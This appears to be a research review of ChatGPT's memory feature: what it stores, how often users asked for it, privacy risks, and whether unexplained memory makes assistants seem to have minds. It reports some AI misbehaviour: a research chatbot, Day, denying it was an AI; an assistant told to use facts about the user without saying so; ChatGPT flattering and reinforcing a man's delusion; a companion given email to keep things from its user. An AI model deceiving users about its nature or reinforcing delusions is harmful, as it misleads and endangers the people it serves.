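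A larger survey at Northern Kentucky University, reported by Ghimire, Dhungana and colleagues in *Cybersecurity Assessment of ChatGPT's Memory Feature*, also found gaps in users' knowledge. It covered 150 people while the feature was still new. Many had used ChatGPT extensively but did not know about the feature, and most of those who had heard of it did not know in detail how to manage it. Awareness may have grown since then.

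### Reactions to seeing the notes

For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds. The participants thought that ChatGPT doesn't forget, unlike a person, and that its memory is more detailed and accurate than a person's and has no emotions. They thought both kinds of memory could help build a relationship.

When they learned what ChatGPT remembered about them, most participants found it worse than they had expected, which communication researchers call a negative expectancy violation. They had credited ChatGPT with a detailed memory that never forgets, but people can believe in such a memory without picturing their own remarks in it. The participants wanted memory to be easier to see, reach and control.

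People in another small study were calmer. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) examines how personal information affects the software that ChatGPT produces for 20 of its users. Seventeen already knew that ChatGPT personalizes its answers. Six had no saved memories, because they had disabled the feature or ChatGPT had not created any. The other 14 read theirs and generally found them accurate, although several noticed entries that were outdated or came from a one-off conversation they didn't consider meaningful.

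One of the 14 said the only "scary" thing was that ChatGPT had saved their date of birth. An entry can be accurate and still be something the user never expected, which may be why one group found its memories mostly correct while most of the other group was unpleasantly surprised. The studies also recruited different people, and with 20 in each, chance could account for some of the difference.

### Who asked for the notes

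In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the data of 80 ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Most were in Europe or the United States. The users had obtained their histories through the right of access in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to research.

ChatGPT saved memories with a tool called "bio", which returned a confirmation each time. The researchers searched the histories for the wording of that confirmation, then traced each one to the saved memory and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people, or about 32 for each of the 65. In the conversations that produced any memories, roughly one user message in eleven led to one.

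Dash and colleagues checked whether users had asked for each memory entry by searching the preceding message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". They found an explicit request in only 84 messages, or 4 percent, and found none from 40 of the 65 people.

A keyword search would miss "from now on, call me Sam", as well as any request made two messages earlier. It would also count a question about which store sells running shoes, unless its rules excluded that use of "store". But even if the search had missed five real requests for each one it found, the system would still have saved three quarters of the entries without being asked.

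Two other analyses use a larger collection. For *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella collected full ChatGPT exports from about 1,200 donors and studied 12,112 memories from 766 of them. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) looked for health information in 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and in the memories of 766 of them. The matching number and the projects' shared background suggest that the 766 people are the same in both studies, so the results don't independently confirm each other.

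| Analysis | People with memories | Records | Detected requests | Method of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | 65 | 2,050 entries | 4% | Keywords in the user's preceding message |
| Garimella | 766 | 12,112 entries | 0.6% | Apparently labels assigned by GPT-5 |
| Zaman and Hoque | 766 | 7,051 logs, apparently grouped by conversation | 4.64% | Keywords in four languages, with allowance for misspellings |

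For what seems to be the same group of people, Garimella's share works out to about 73 requests and Zaman and Hoque's to about 327. The result clearly depends on the detection method, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. Zaman and Hoque tuned their method on 200 messages. A looser rule had counted casual questions such as "do you remember the news?" as commands, and a stricter one had missed commands with obvious typing errors. Still, all three analyses put requests below 5 percent.

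The low figures show that ChatGPT's saved memories are not mainly things people told it to remember. But people don't necessarily object to a memory they didn't ask for. Someone who mentions being vegetarian while asking for recipes may be glad not to have to repeat it.

All of these records come from the saved memories system that preceded the one OpenAI announced in June 2026. The newer background profile doesn't depend on individual requests, so the share of memories that users asked for may be even lower, but these studies didn't measure it. Zaman and Hoque report that, to the best of their knowledge, the files users can now export no longer contain memory entries, which would prevent researchers from repeating these analyses on current accounts.

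The donors also differ from ordinary users in that they knew how to export their data and were willing to hand it over, so the sample probably excludes some of the people with the most to hide. Because Dash and colleagues recovered the notes from conversation histories, their count may include entries that users later deleted.

### What the notes contain

About 65 percent of the memories Garimella studied contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Typical entries recorded that a user was building an app with a particular programming tool or wanted short replies with bullet points.

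Dash and colleagues found psychological content in 52 percent of entries, which need not conflict with other findings because they defined it broadly. Their definition covers emotions, desires, intentions, beliefs and other mental states, and "desires" includes ordinary preferences and goals. Desires appeared in 73 percent of the psychological entries, or about 38 percent of all entries, while emotions appeared in about 7 percent of all entries. The 52 percent therefore includes entries ranging from a taste in food to a note that someone had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

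According to the same study, 28 percent of entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. Seven percent contained special-category data, which the law protects more strictly and which includes health, religion and political opinions. These shares are rough. GPT-4o labelled the entries, and when two of the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, they agreed with each other 88 percent of the time and with the model 74 percent of the time. For psychological content, agreement with the model was 93 percent.

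Only 7 percent of entries contained special-category data, but 54 percent of participants had at least one such entry, and 35 percent had something about their health. Participants had about 32 entries each, so many people will have one they would rather keep private.

The figures from Dash and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's effort to stop ChatGPT from saving sensitive information without being asked only partly worked. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7 percent) contained special-category data, but the keyword search found only 84 requests to remember anything. Even if all 84 concerned special-category data, about 60 of the special-category entries would have no detected request behind them.

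Garimella found working credentials in two memories. One held a database username and password from a student's homework, and the other held a token that would give anyone access to an account's analytics. Twenty-three memories held medical records, and those Garimella checked by hand included specific details such as drug names and doses. Another recorded overdue mortgage payments and the threat of losing the home. Such cases were a small fraction of the total, and Garimella calls the work a first pass that was done in a few hours with AI tools and still needs manual checking.

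Some notes are about people's reliance on ChatGPT itself. Dash and colleagues quote one about a user who depends heavily on its advice because they can't easily reach their doctors and are short of money. Garimella had a model review the full memory lists of 577 people who had at least three memories each. It found signs that 64 of them relied on ChatGPT for medical advice and 78 for financial advice.

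Health is also where saved notes seem to differ most from conversations, but two measures in the same study conflict. Zaman and Hoque used a language model to label conversations and memory logs, and report personal health information in 21 percent of the conversations and 41 percent of the logs. Of the health-related logs, 62 percent concerned age, gender or occupation rather than an illness. The model also scored each log for risk, and gave 82 percent of them the lowest score, which was for text with no personal health data. These included more than half of the logs it had labelled as health disclosures. Based on the risk scores, health information appeared in about 18 percent of memory logs, slightly less than in conversations.

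The most sensitive material made up about 3.6 percent of both memory logs and conversations. Descriptions of symptoms made up about 1.8 percent of memory logs, compared with 3.4 percent of conversations. These figures don't support Zaman and Hoque's claim that memory disproportionately retains high-risk diagnostic information.

Their examples do support a different concern, that a remark can lose its date when it becomes a note. In one example, with details altered to protect the user, an entry says in the present tense that the user has a persistent dry cough and a slight fever in the evenings. People who ask about a cough usually expect it to go away. The entry doesn't say when the user had these symptoms, so a model that receives it months later could treat them as current.

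### How faithful the notes are

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of memory content is directly grounded in what users said. They measured this as the share of each entry's wording that also appears in the user's history. The overlap was 47 percent when they compared each entry with only the message that triggered it, 63 percent when they included earlier messages from the same conversation, and 70 percent when they also included earlier memories from that conversation.

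A longer text will contain more of any entry's words, even by chance. The history used for the 84 percent figure also included memories that ChatGPT had written earlier, so a new note could score well partly by repeating an old one. Overlap also doesn't measure whether a fact is attributed to the right person. If a user had written that their sister was vegetarian, a note that the user was vegetarian would score nearly as high as a correct one.

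The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rate how well the user's history supported each entry. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. On a sample of 50, its ratings agreed with the two human checkers' ratings about 94 percent of the time. These results are better evidence of fidelity than the 84 percent, and they are fairly reassuring. An average list of 32 entries would still contain about three doubtful ones, although some of those came from sources GPT-4o didn't have access to, such as an uploaded file.

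Many of the inferences are small, but they can turn a single request into a lasting record of a person's tastes. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the request could have been for a friend's playlist. After an Axios reporter asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, ChatGPT remembered that the reporter didn't care for lentils.

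A stored note can also match the conversation but be wrong about the user. People ask questions for relatives, write fiction and change their minds. Only the user can catch the resulting errors, because a judge comparing the note with the chat would find no mismatch. In the Kentucky study, Ghimire and colleagues assessed 297 stored items from 55 accounts, most of which belonged to college students. They rated 11 percent of the items as low in accuracy and 18 percent as lacking relevance, and considered only 38 percent accurate, secure and useful for future conversations.

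### What the mistakes cost

Users are most likely to expose themselves if they believe that a chat's contents disappear when it ends, because they then have little reason to hold back a diagnosis or a colleague's name. Zhang and colleagues warn of this false sense of security, although they didn't measure whether people with this belief actually disclose more. Zaman and Hoque write that people treat health questions as temporary consultations, but they analysed chat logs and didn't ask the users what they expected. Even a chat held with memory off may be used later. OpenAI says that when a user turns memory on, ChatGPT may create new remembered information from any chats still in their history.

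Someone who opens a new chat for a second opinion, believing that it starts blank, may not get an independent one, because the model's context window may already contain their own view.

People who think ChatGPT stores only what they ask it to have no reason to check for anything else it has saved. OpenAI's documentation made this mistake easier to make. Dash and colleagues point out that it described memories as details users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, but also said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. Users also could not rely on the "Memory updated" notice to discover the mistake, because when Zaman and Hoque tested the feature, the notice did not appear every time ChatGPT saved something.

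Even careful users may overlook details that could identify them. Zhang's participants withheld card numbers and addresses, but ordinary facts can also identify someone when listed together. Garimella gives the example of three entries that record a user's city, their job title and employer, and their pregnant wife's first name. GPT-5 rated 83 percent of the 577 people with at least three memories at medium risk of identification and 2.3 percent at high risk. These ratings are estimates, and the post doesn't report an attempt to identify anyone. One of Zhang's participants worried that someone could identify a person by cross-checking scattered details.

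The notes also contain information about people who never used the account. Garimella found identifying information about others in 5.8 percent of memories, and more than a quarter of the users had at least one such memory. The details included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. Users who are relaxed about their own privacy may not have considered that the notes cover their family too.

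Users who overestimate an assistant's memory usually lose only time. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes programmers who referred to earlier sessions that the model could not access. One asked the model to repeat instructions they had given it and since forgotten, and it replied that it kept nothing between interactions. The study excluded cases where users had pasted in the earlier text, since they evidently knew that the model needed it. An assistant that searches old chats might now be able to answer the programmer's question, so the same assumption may be correct for newer products.

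People who confuse memory with training also mainly get less useful answers, if the confusion makes them withhold harmless details. The harm from believing that ChatGPT never forgets depends on what the user expects it to remember. In the conversations Dash and colleagues studied, about ten out of eleven messages led to no saved memory. For most of what people type, the worst result is having to explain it again. But someone who mentioned a nut allergy once, and now leaves it out when asking for a recipe, is relying on a memory that may not have been saved.

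## Does unexplained memory make an assistant seem to have a mind of its own?

In OpenAI's Singapore example, the assistant makes a personal and correct remark about cramped restaurant seating that nothing in the current conversation explains. A user who has forgotten mentioning the preference and has never heard of stored notes has to find another explanation.

Unexplained memory may increase both perceived agency and mind attribution, which means treating the assistant as something that knows, wants, feels or judges. There is some evidence that people see a mind in an assistant when its remarks show that it knows things about them. They may do so because they don't know about its saved notes, but this is largely untested. The cause matters more for design, because explaining the notes can only correct the belief if it comes from not knowing about them.

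### Four beliefs that a knowing remark can produce

The assistant's notes are tied to the account, so if a user's brother borrowed the phone, the assistant would make the same remark to the brother. A user who doesn't know this could conclude that the assistant recognizes him as an acquaintance would.

"It chose to raise this" is closer to the truth, because either a search that ranked old text by relevance or the model itself, as it wrote the reply, selected the seating preference from everything stored. The user's only mistake is to add a motive, such as concern for their comfort.

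A third conclusion users may draw is that the assistant has grown. When its replies fit a user better in June than they did in March, it can seem to have got to know them better. Unless the company has released a new model in the meantime, only the notes have changed.

Some software encourages the impression that an assistant has a mind of its own. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source projects for building personal assistants and AI companions (chatbots that people use as friends or partners). In a companion program named pulse, a timer runs the model while the user is away and prompts it to choose between exploring, creating something, contacting the user, and resting. Even when the model chooses rest, the program saves a short record and gives it to the model the next time the timer goes off. The companion can then tell the user how it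 spent the time. Sentient, an assistant program, can merge duplicate notes about the user and resolve contradictions while the user is away. The user may then get different replies without being told what changed.

The last belief a user might form is "it is spying on me". This is partly right. The assistant did not overhear information that the user typed in, but the company did keep it, usually without the user asking it to. Users who feel watched will probably confide less, whereas feeling recognized may lead them to confide more. A study that combined these beliefs into a single score could therefore find no change when one had risen and another had fallen.

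### How an explanation changes the odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters whether the user has heard of notes. Two people receive the remark about cramped seating. The first considers only two explanations: the assistant worked out what they are like from how they write, or it gave generic advice that happened to fit. The second also considers that someone or something gave it notes.

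| Explanation | Chance of such a remark if true | First user, before and after the remark | Second user, before and after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has worked me out | 50% | 10% → 74% | 5% → 11% |
| Generic advice that happened to fit | 2% | 90% → 26% | 45% → 4% |
| It was given notes | 40% | Not considered | 50% → 85% |

The first user's 74 percent comes from multiplying each starting belief by the chance of the remark under that explanation. The result is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 for insight and 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 for luck, so insight accounts for 74 percent of the total. The second user does the same calculation but includes a third explanation, the notes, which account for most of the total and leave belief in insight at 11 percent.

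The first user drew a reasonable conclusion from the two explanations they considered. Insight is the better of the two, and it stays nearly three times as likely as luck for both users. But the first user didn't consider the true explanation, which is notes. Even a faint awareness of it helps a good deal. If the second user had started with only a 10 percent belief in notes, their belief in insight would have ended at 44 percent, compared with 74 percent for the first user.

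The same arithmetic suggests that an explanation weakens only beliefs about how the assistant got the information, such as "it has worked me out" and "it recognizes me". Users could still believe "it chose to raise this", because a note doesn't explain why the assistant brought up one fact rather than another. Learning about the notes may well strengthen the belief that "it is spying on me".

Real users don't calculate like this, and many will see a mind in an assistant for reasons unrelated to memory, such as its fluent conversation. The numbers only show which way an explanation should shift the beliefs of someone who weighs the alternatives.

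### Why people might settle on a mind

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out a theory of why people would fill such a gap with a mind. The paper is about anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human. As Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues summarize the theory in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), people anthropomorphize more when something brings their knowledge of humans to mind, when they want to understand or predict the thing in front of them (known as effectance motivation), and when they want social connection.

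*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz et al., 2010) tested effectance motivation, the desire to understand and predict one's surroundings. People anthropomorphized nonhuman things more when the experimenters made those things seem less predictable or gave people more reason to predict them well. A final experiment found that anthropomorphizing something made it seem easier to predict and understand. If that holds for assistants, a user who explains a surprising remark by deciding that the assistant "just gets me" will no longer be puzzled by it and will have less reason to look for another explanation.

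Memory can make an assistant hard to predict for someone who doesn't know about it. The assistant might remark on cramped seating in one chat and say nothing personal in the next, because the system found no relevant note. This pattern makes sense to someone who knows about the notes. Effectance motivation therefore supports the second part of the hypothesis, that the problem comes from users not knowing about the memory.

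The other two factors don't depend on whether the memory is explained. A friend might say "Since you dislike cramped seating", so the phrase may remind users of human friends whether or not they know about the notes. A lonely user may want the assistant to be someone, and explaining context windows doesn't make that user less lonely. The theory therefore gives reasons to expect memory to have an effect with or without an explanation, and only data can show how much of the effect an explanation would remove.

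### A simulation in which the user didn't know

Yan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran the closest test of unexplained memory in November 2026. Language models played both the user and the assistant in 23,400 conversations, on topics from technical help to personal problems.

Each simulated user had five ordinary facts about themselves, for example that "Jordan" works in payroll for a hospital in Columbus from 7 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. on weekdays. In half of the set-ups, the assistant received the same five facts and was told they came from earlier sessions. Its instructions were to use the facts naturally without announcing that it had them. Nobody told the simulated user that the assistant had the facts or that the two had talked before.

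The researchers then measured how many of the user's messages treated the assistant as having a mind. "What do you think?" counted, and so did "I haven't told anyone this", because it treats the assistant as a listener. Messages that only said thanks did not count. A small language model, trained on labels from a larger one, labelled the messages. Two trained people checked the method, but on only 30 messages of the relevant kind.

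About 34 percent of user messages attributed a mind to the assistant. Yan and colleagues found that memory raised this share by an average of 3.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.0 to 5.5). Simulated users sent about five messages per conversation, so the increase amounts to roughly one more such message every six conversations.

The results behind this average varied widely, depending on which model played the user. Memory added 9.2 points with GPT-6.1 Sol, 3.8 with GPT-6-luna, 1.0 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and nothing with OSim-8B, a model trained specifically to imitate human behavior. Only the first two increases were statistically significant. It is hard to say which of these four models a real person most resembles, so the effect on real users could be anywhere from absent to substantial.

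Simulated users' first reactions to an unexplained fact are more informative. Right after the assistant's first reply, 12.8 percent asked how it knew, compared with 1.2 percent when it had no memory. Only about half of the first replies in the memory condition appeared to use any of the facts, so perhaps a quarter of the users who saw one asked about it.

Yan and colleagues count "How did you know that?" as mind attribution, because the user is treating the assistant as something that knows. This fits their definition, but a sensible person who suspected a hidden note would ask the same thing. When the researchers left these questions out, the effect of memory fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points. A good part of the measured effect therefore comes from users looking for an explanation, which is the first step in the hypothesis, rather than settling on the wrong one.

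Attribution also tended to fade. With three of the four user models, it peaked at the second exchange. One of the researchers read 40 longer conversations that had attribution at the second exchange and found that it later faded in 32, most often because the conversation turned to the task. A surprising remark may produce a passing reaction more often than a lasting belief. But each conversation was a single session of at most ten exchanges, and someone who uses an assistant every day for a year would encounter many more surprising remarks.

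Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that could push the result in either direction. A real person may remember mentioning the payroll job, which would explain why the assistant brings it up. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about AI systems, possibly including their memory features, so a model playing an ordinary person may draw on more information than that person would have. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's characteristics mattered much more to people than to simulated users, and they warn that their own results may therefore understate the effect of the assistant's characteristics.

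A more basic limit of the design is that every assistant with memory had instructions not to mention it, so the study compared only unannounced memory with no memory. If some of these assistants had said "I have a note from an earlier chat", comparing them with the others would have shown how much not mentioning memory mattered.

### What people thought before and after they saw the notes

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), a study with real people, did reveal the notes, but only at the end. For about a month, 22 adults, most of them in their twenties, chatted with Day, a companion chatbot the researchers had built. On average, they had nine sessions and sent 168 messages.

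Day's memory worked much like a background profile. At the start of each session, one model read the participant's entire chat history and wrote a psychological profile, advice on how to talk to them, a selection of memories and goals for the conversation. A second model received all of this with every message and wrote Day's replies. The researchers also switched Day between two strategies on fixed dates. One made it dig into a topic and resist attempts to change the subject, and the other made it get "bored" and move on.

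One participant's notes include a possible example. She had told Day that she dislikes coffee but drinks it every day, and called it "liquid responsibility". The system stored the remark, and a later list of goals included exploring what the coffee ritual meant to her. If Day had then asked about coffee, she would have seen curiosity in a question that came from that list.

Before the reveal, 11 of the 22 participants reported that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. Sixteen thought it adjusted to their feedback. Six described its memory as a form of agency. One of them enjoyed being asked how her workday had ended, but another found its memory unsettling because "no friend is gonna remember and retain as much".

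In a final interview, the researchers showed each participant their own profile, the stored memories and Day's goals. All 22 reinterpreted their conversations. One had believed Day learned that they didn't want to go deeper, but now realized that the version they were talking to never went deeper with anyone. Another concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". A third participant didn't care, and compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which nobody needs to understand to use.

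Yet participants kept saying that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on", and 16 still credited it with responding to them. A later paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), takes this as a sign that knowledge doesn't simply overwrite experience. It calls this attitude pragmatic anthropomorphism, in which people treat the AI as a social partner while keeping in mind that it is artificial.

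However, the verbs people use are weak evidence of what they believe. People who say a car "doesn't want to start" don't think it has wishes, and "Day wanted depth" is much shorter than an accurate description of a prompt. All 22 interpretations changed, which is at least as important as the verbs staying the same. The study has no numerical ratings from before and after the reveal, so it doesn't show how far beliefs moved.

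The study by Yun and colleagues also can't isolate the effect of memory, because every participant talked to a Day with memory, with no comparison group. They conclude that continuity of memory was the strongest cue to agency, but their own counts don't obviously support this ranking, since six people mentioned memory as agency and 11 mentioned the sense of an agenda. Day also had instructions to present itself as human, and when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. The participants had agreed to chat with an AI that imitates people, but the denial could still have raised perceived agency, regardless of memory.

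The 11 participants who sensed an agenda were also right that there was one, because the researchers had written the strategies and a model had drawn up goals for each session. The reveal confirmed this and corrected any mistake about whose agenda it was, which participants could reasonably have got wrong.

Seeing the notes can even strengthen one of the four beliefs. In a companion study, also with Day, participants saw charts of their personal values, which a model had inferred from their chats, and the reasoning behind each score. Yun and colleagues report that 13 of 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values, and that five preferred the model's portrait to the one from their own questionnaire answers. They didn't conclude that Day had values itself, but an accurate, well-argued profile may give plenty of support to someone who thinks "it has worked me out."

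### People who built the memory themselves

If not understanding the memory were the main reason an assistant seems to have a mind of its own, people who had set up the memory themselves should rarely get that impression. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten such people, all women aged 19 to 37, who had given general-purpose models external memory, scheduled wake-ups or tools. Six had no programming experience before they started, and nine considered the result a romantic partner.

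One interviewee mentioned in passing to her AI companion that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later, after a scheduled wake-up, the companion searched the school's website without being asked. She was deeply moved. The interviewer asked whether it would matter that a program had triggered the behavior. She answered that "waking him up was programmed", but that what he did next was his own decision at that moment.

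Her explanation of the mechanism is accurate. A timer started the model, the school came from an old conversation, and nobody had instructed the model to look it up. She credits her companion with choosing to mention the school, and no note explains that choice. As in the worked example, a user can know exactly where the information came from and still think "it chose to raise this."

The belief also influenced what she built. She went to considerable trouble to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals, partly so that it could keep some things private from her. Another participant kept a file of her companion's wishes. A third had trouble with an agent that modified files on her computer, and then restricted it to reading them. People who see an assistant as having a life of its own may let it act unobserved, which can have practical consequences whatever they believe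 about its consciousness.

Feng and colleagues recruited people who already had lasting relationships with their companions, so anyone who lost interest after learning how the memory worked would not have been in the sample. The ten interviews show that people can understand the memory and still attribute a mind to the companion, but they don't show how often this happens. They are still a problem for any claim that telling users how memory works will be enough to prevent that attribution.

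### What experiments with people have found

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment at Google DeepMind. 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, a second group's received a summary of an intake survey, and a third group's kept nothing. Participants didn't learn which version they had until the end.

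How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on how often they had talked to it than on whether it had information about them. This suggests that memory doesn't strongly affect how people regard an assistant. It is a weaker test of unexplained memory, because people are unlikely to be puzzled when a chatbot refers to yesterday's conversation on the same subject. People can also feel close to something without thinking it has a mind.

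Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial that did find an effect on beliefs about minds. In it, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied whether a chatbot could access previous chats. Access did not change how appealing people found the chatbot or their social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool and raised their general perception that AI is conscious. This is the most direct evidence here from real people for the first part of the hypothesis.

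In a German experiment, participants knew where the robot's information about them came from. For *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) asked participants for six facts about themselves, such as their comfort food and current hobby. A week later, 43 of them watched two videos of a humanoid robot head answering the same six prompts. In one video, for example, it suggested ordering pizza. In the other, it might suggest ramen and add that the viewer had mentioned it as a comfort meal.

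The version with memory seemed warmer and more trustworthy. Its overall sociability score was 0.6 standard deviations higher, a medium-sized effect, while ratings of how creepy or weird the robot seemed didn't change. These viewers had filled in the questionnaire themselves, and the robot's line reminded them of it, so memory can improve the social impression a machine makes even when people know where the facts came from. However, a video about ramen is a mild test, and the result might differ for a remark about a more sensitive subject, such as someone's divorce.

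Hasan, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *M2HRI*, where 15 people watched two small robots talk with someone else. When the robots had memory, the conversation seemed more natural to the viewers, and the robots seemed more aware of the person's preferences. The viewers had told the robots nothing, so their impression didn't depend on being surprised by what the robots remembered about them.

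### Whether it is the user rather than the memory

Loneliness and the wish for company may matter more than the assistant's memory. In the Carnegie Mellon simulation, telling the simulated user to be anxious about abandonment raised mind attribution by 13.4 points, and telling it that it lacked meaningful connection added 10.2. Both effects are several times that of memory. A strong need to understand and predict things, the trait closest to effectance motivation, added 7.6 points.

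These comparisons are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem, because nobody matched the traits and the memory for strength. The researchers described each trait to the simulated user in a few emphatic sentences, whereas the memory consisted of five deliberately dull facts. Some of the trait descriptions also invite the behavior directly, since a model playing someone who seeks reassurance will naturally ask the assistant what it thinks.

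*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) provides better evidence about loneliness. It assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. In the chatbot group, people with a stronger desire for social connection anthropomorphized Replika more, and those who anthropomorphized it more reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends.

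The researchers couldn't assign people to want company, so some other difference between participants could explain the link. However, Guingrich and Graziano cite an earlier experiment by Epley and colleagues that manipulated the desire for company. In that experiment, which didn't involve memory, participants who were told they were the type to end up alone attributed more mind to technology than others did.

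An assistant's manner might also make it seem to have a mind, but it had little effect in the simulation. When instructed to flatter the user and keep the conversation going, the assistant described itself as thinking or feeling much more often (by 15.2 points), but the simulated users were hardly more likely to attribute a mind to it. Yan and colleagues note that these users responded more to what the assistant knew about them than to its style. Real people are probably not as indifferent to flattery, and the researchers caution against concluding that sycophantic assistants are safe.

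The two accounts may also combine. A lonely person could be more inclined to feel recognized by a remark about cramped seating, while someone with plenty of friends could think little of it. The average effect across all users would then be small even if the effect on some of them were large.

### Where talk of agency is partly right

Describing an assistant as an agent can be accurate. Yun and colleagues define a chatbot's agency as its capacity to take goal-directed actions within the limits set by its programming and training. By this definition, agency comes in degrees. A program that labels photos has very little, and a model that plans and carries out a task with many steps has more. An assistant that searches old emails, decides that a receipt is relevant and changes a restaurant booking has quite a lot, and a user who ignored that could be surprised by what it does.

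Memory is not evidence that an assistant feels concern or loyalty, or that it knows the user personally. The companion that looked up the school did take an action that no person had chosen for it, but the stored remark is no evidence that it did so because the school mattered to it. Similarly, the remark about the seating preference shows that the preference was in the context window and that the model used it. This would be true whether the assistant had a rich inner life or none at all.

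### Delusions and court complaints

Since 2025, journalists and lawyers have described people who, over long exchanges with a chatbot, developed beliefs detached from reality or came to depend on it heavily. Some of them say memory contributed, which it could do in two ways. An assistant can carry a stored belief into new chats, where the model's tendency to agree reinforces it. And if the assistant mentions something the user has forgotten saying, without explaining how it knows, a user who is already suspicious or elated could take this for mind-reading.

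*Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, New York Times, August 2025) describes how ChatGPT, over three weeks and about 300 hours, encouraged a Canadian man's belief that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. The article raises the possibility that cross-chat memory strengthens such spirals, because a new chat may no longer be a fresh start. The man stopped believing in the formula after he described it to Google's Gemini, which had none of the chat history and replied that the idea was very unlikely to be true.

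In the same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint alleges that design features including persistent memory fostered psychological dependence. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. The complaint presents only one side's case, and it concerns dependence more than delusion.

Such cases can show that a harm is worth investigating, but they can't show that memory caused it. ChatGPT's memory was on by default for most users, so most people who had trouble with ChatGPT would have had it on. A very long conversation also keeps old material in the context window, even without persistent memory. In April 2025, OpenAI extended memory to all past chats, and in the same month it released and then withdrew an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o. Anyone who got into difficulty that spring could have been affected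 by either change, both, or neither.

Reporters and lawyers also select the worst outcomes, and nobody knows how many people had the same feature and a similar vulnerability without coming to harm. Investigators would need each case's saved notes, with dates, to check whether a delusional belief had entered memory before it appeared in a new chat.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested real people while separately varying whether an assistant had memory and what people were told about it. The DeepMind trial varied memory but kept everyone uninformed until the end, and the Day study varied what people knew but gave everyone an assistant with memory. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) varied what a chatbot told people about its memory. Over two sessions, one version introduced itself as a companion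 that would remember them, and another as a "friendly stranger" that would not. The study examined how people felt about sharing personal information, and the introductions also differed in friendliness.

An experiment to settle this question would need four groups, two using an assistant with memory and two using one without. In each pair, one group would get a plain explanation that the assistant can use notes from earlier chats, and a label on any reply that uses them. The group with the explanation but no memory would show whether the explanation alone changes people's beliefs.

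If people see insight in the assistant because they don't know how its memory works, memory should increase that belief among people who haven't been given an explanation, and much less among those who have. If memory works mainly by making the assistant sound like a friend, the increase should be about the same in both groups. Researchers would have to ask separately about recognition, choice, growth and spying, because the explanation could reduce belief in recognition but increase belief in spying. They would also have to wait long enough before the assistant repeats a remark for some people to forget making it, and ask afterwards who had forgotten.

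The new experiment would need about 3,000 people, even if the explanation completely removed an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues calculated that they needed 380 people per group to reliably detect a difference of that size between two groups. The new experiment compares two differences, which doubles the variance, so it would need about 760 people in each of its four groups. If the explanation removed only half the effect, the total would rise to about 12,000. That is far beyond most university budgets, but small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom already have notes old enough that they may have forgotten them.

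## What has research on recommender systems shown about explanations and controls?

No one has yet run that experiment on assistants, but researchers have long studied explanations and controls in recommender systems. These are the programs that choose which posts, videos, songs or adverts a person sees on services such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

Like an assistant with memory, a recommender builds a profile that users mostly can't see, and the profile affects what it shows them. TikTok, for example, infers an interest in cooking from how long someone watches cooking videos, and then shows more of them. Recommenders also offer partial controls, such as a "Not interested" button, and some explain individual recommendations. Outside researchers have tested whether those explanations are true and whether the buttons work.

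### Facebook users who didn't know about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to roughly match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and income. Facebook's news feed was already leaving out many of their friends' posts. But when asked, 25 of the 40 were sure that a post a friend had shared with everyone would appear in their feed. These 25 thought they missed posts only by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

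The researchers then showed each person two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and the other with what Facebook had put in the feed. Eleven of the 25 discovered they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed these friends never posted, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. The woman quoted in the paper's title had taken a friend's silence as a sign that they weren't close.

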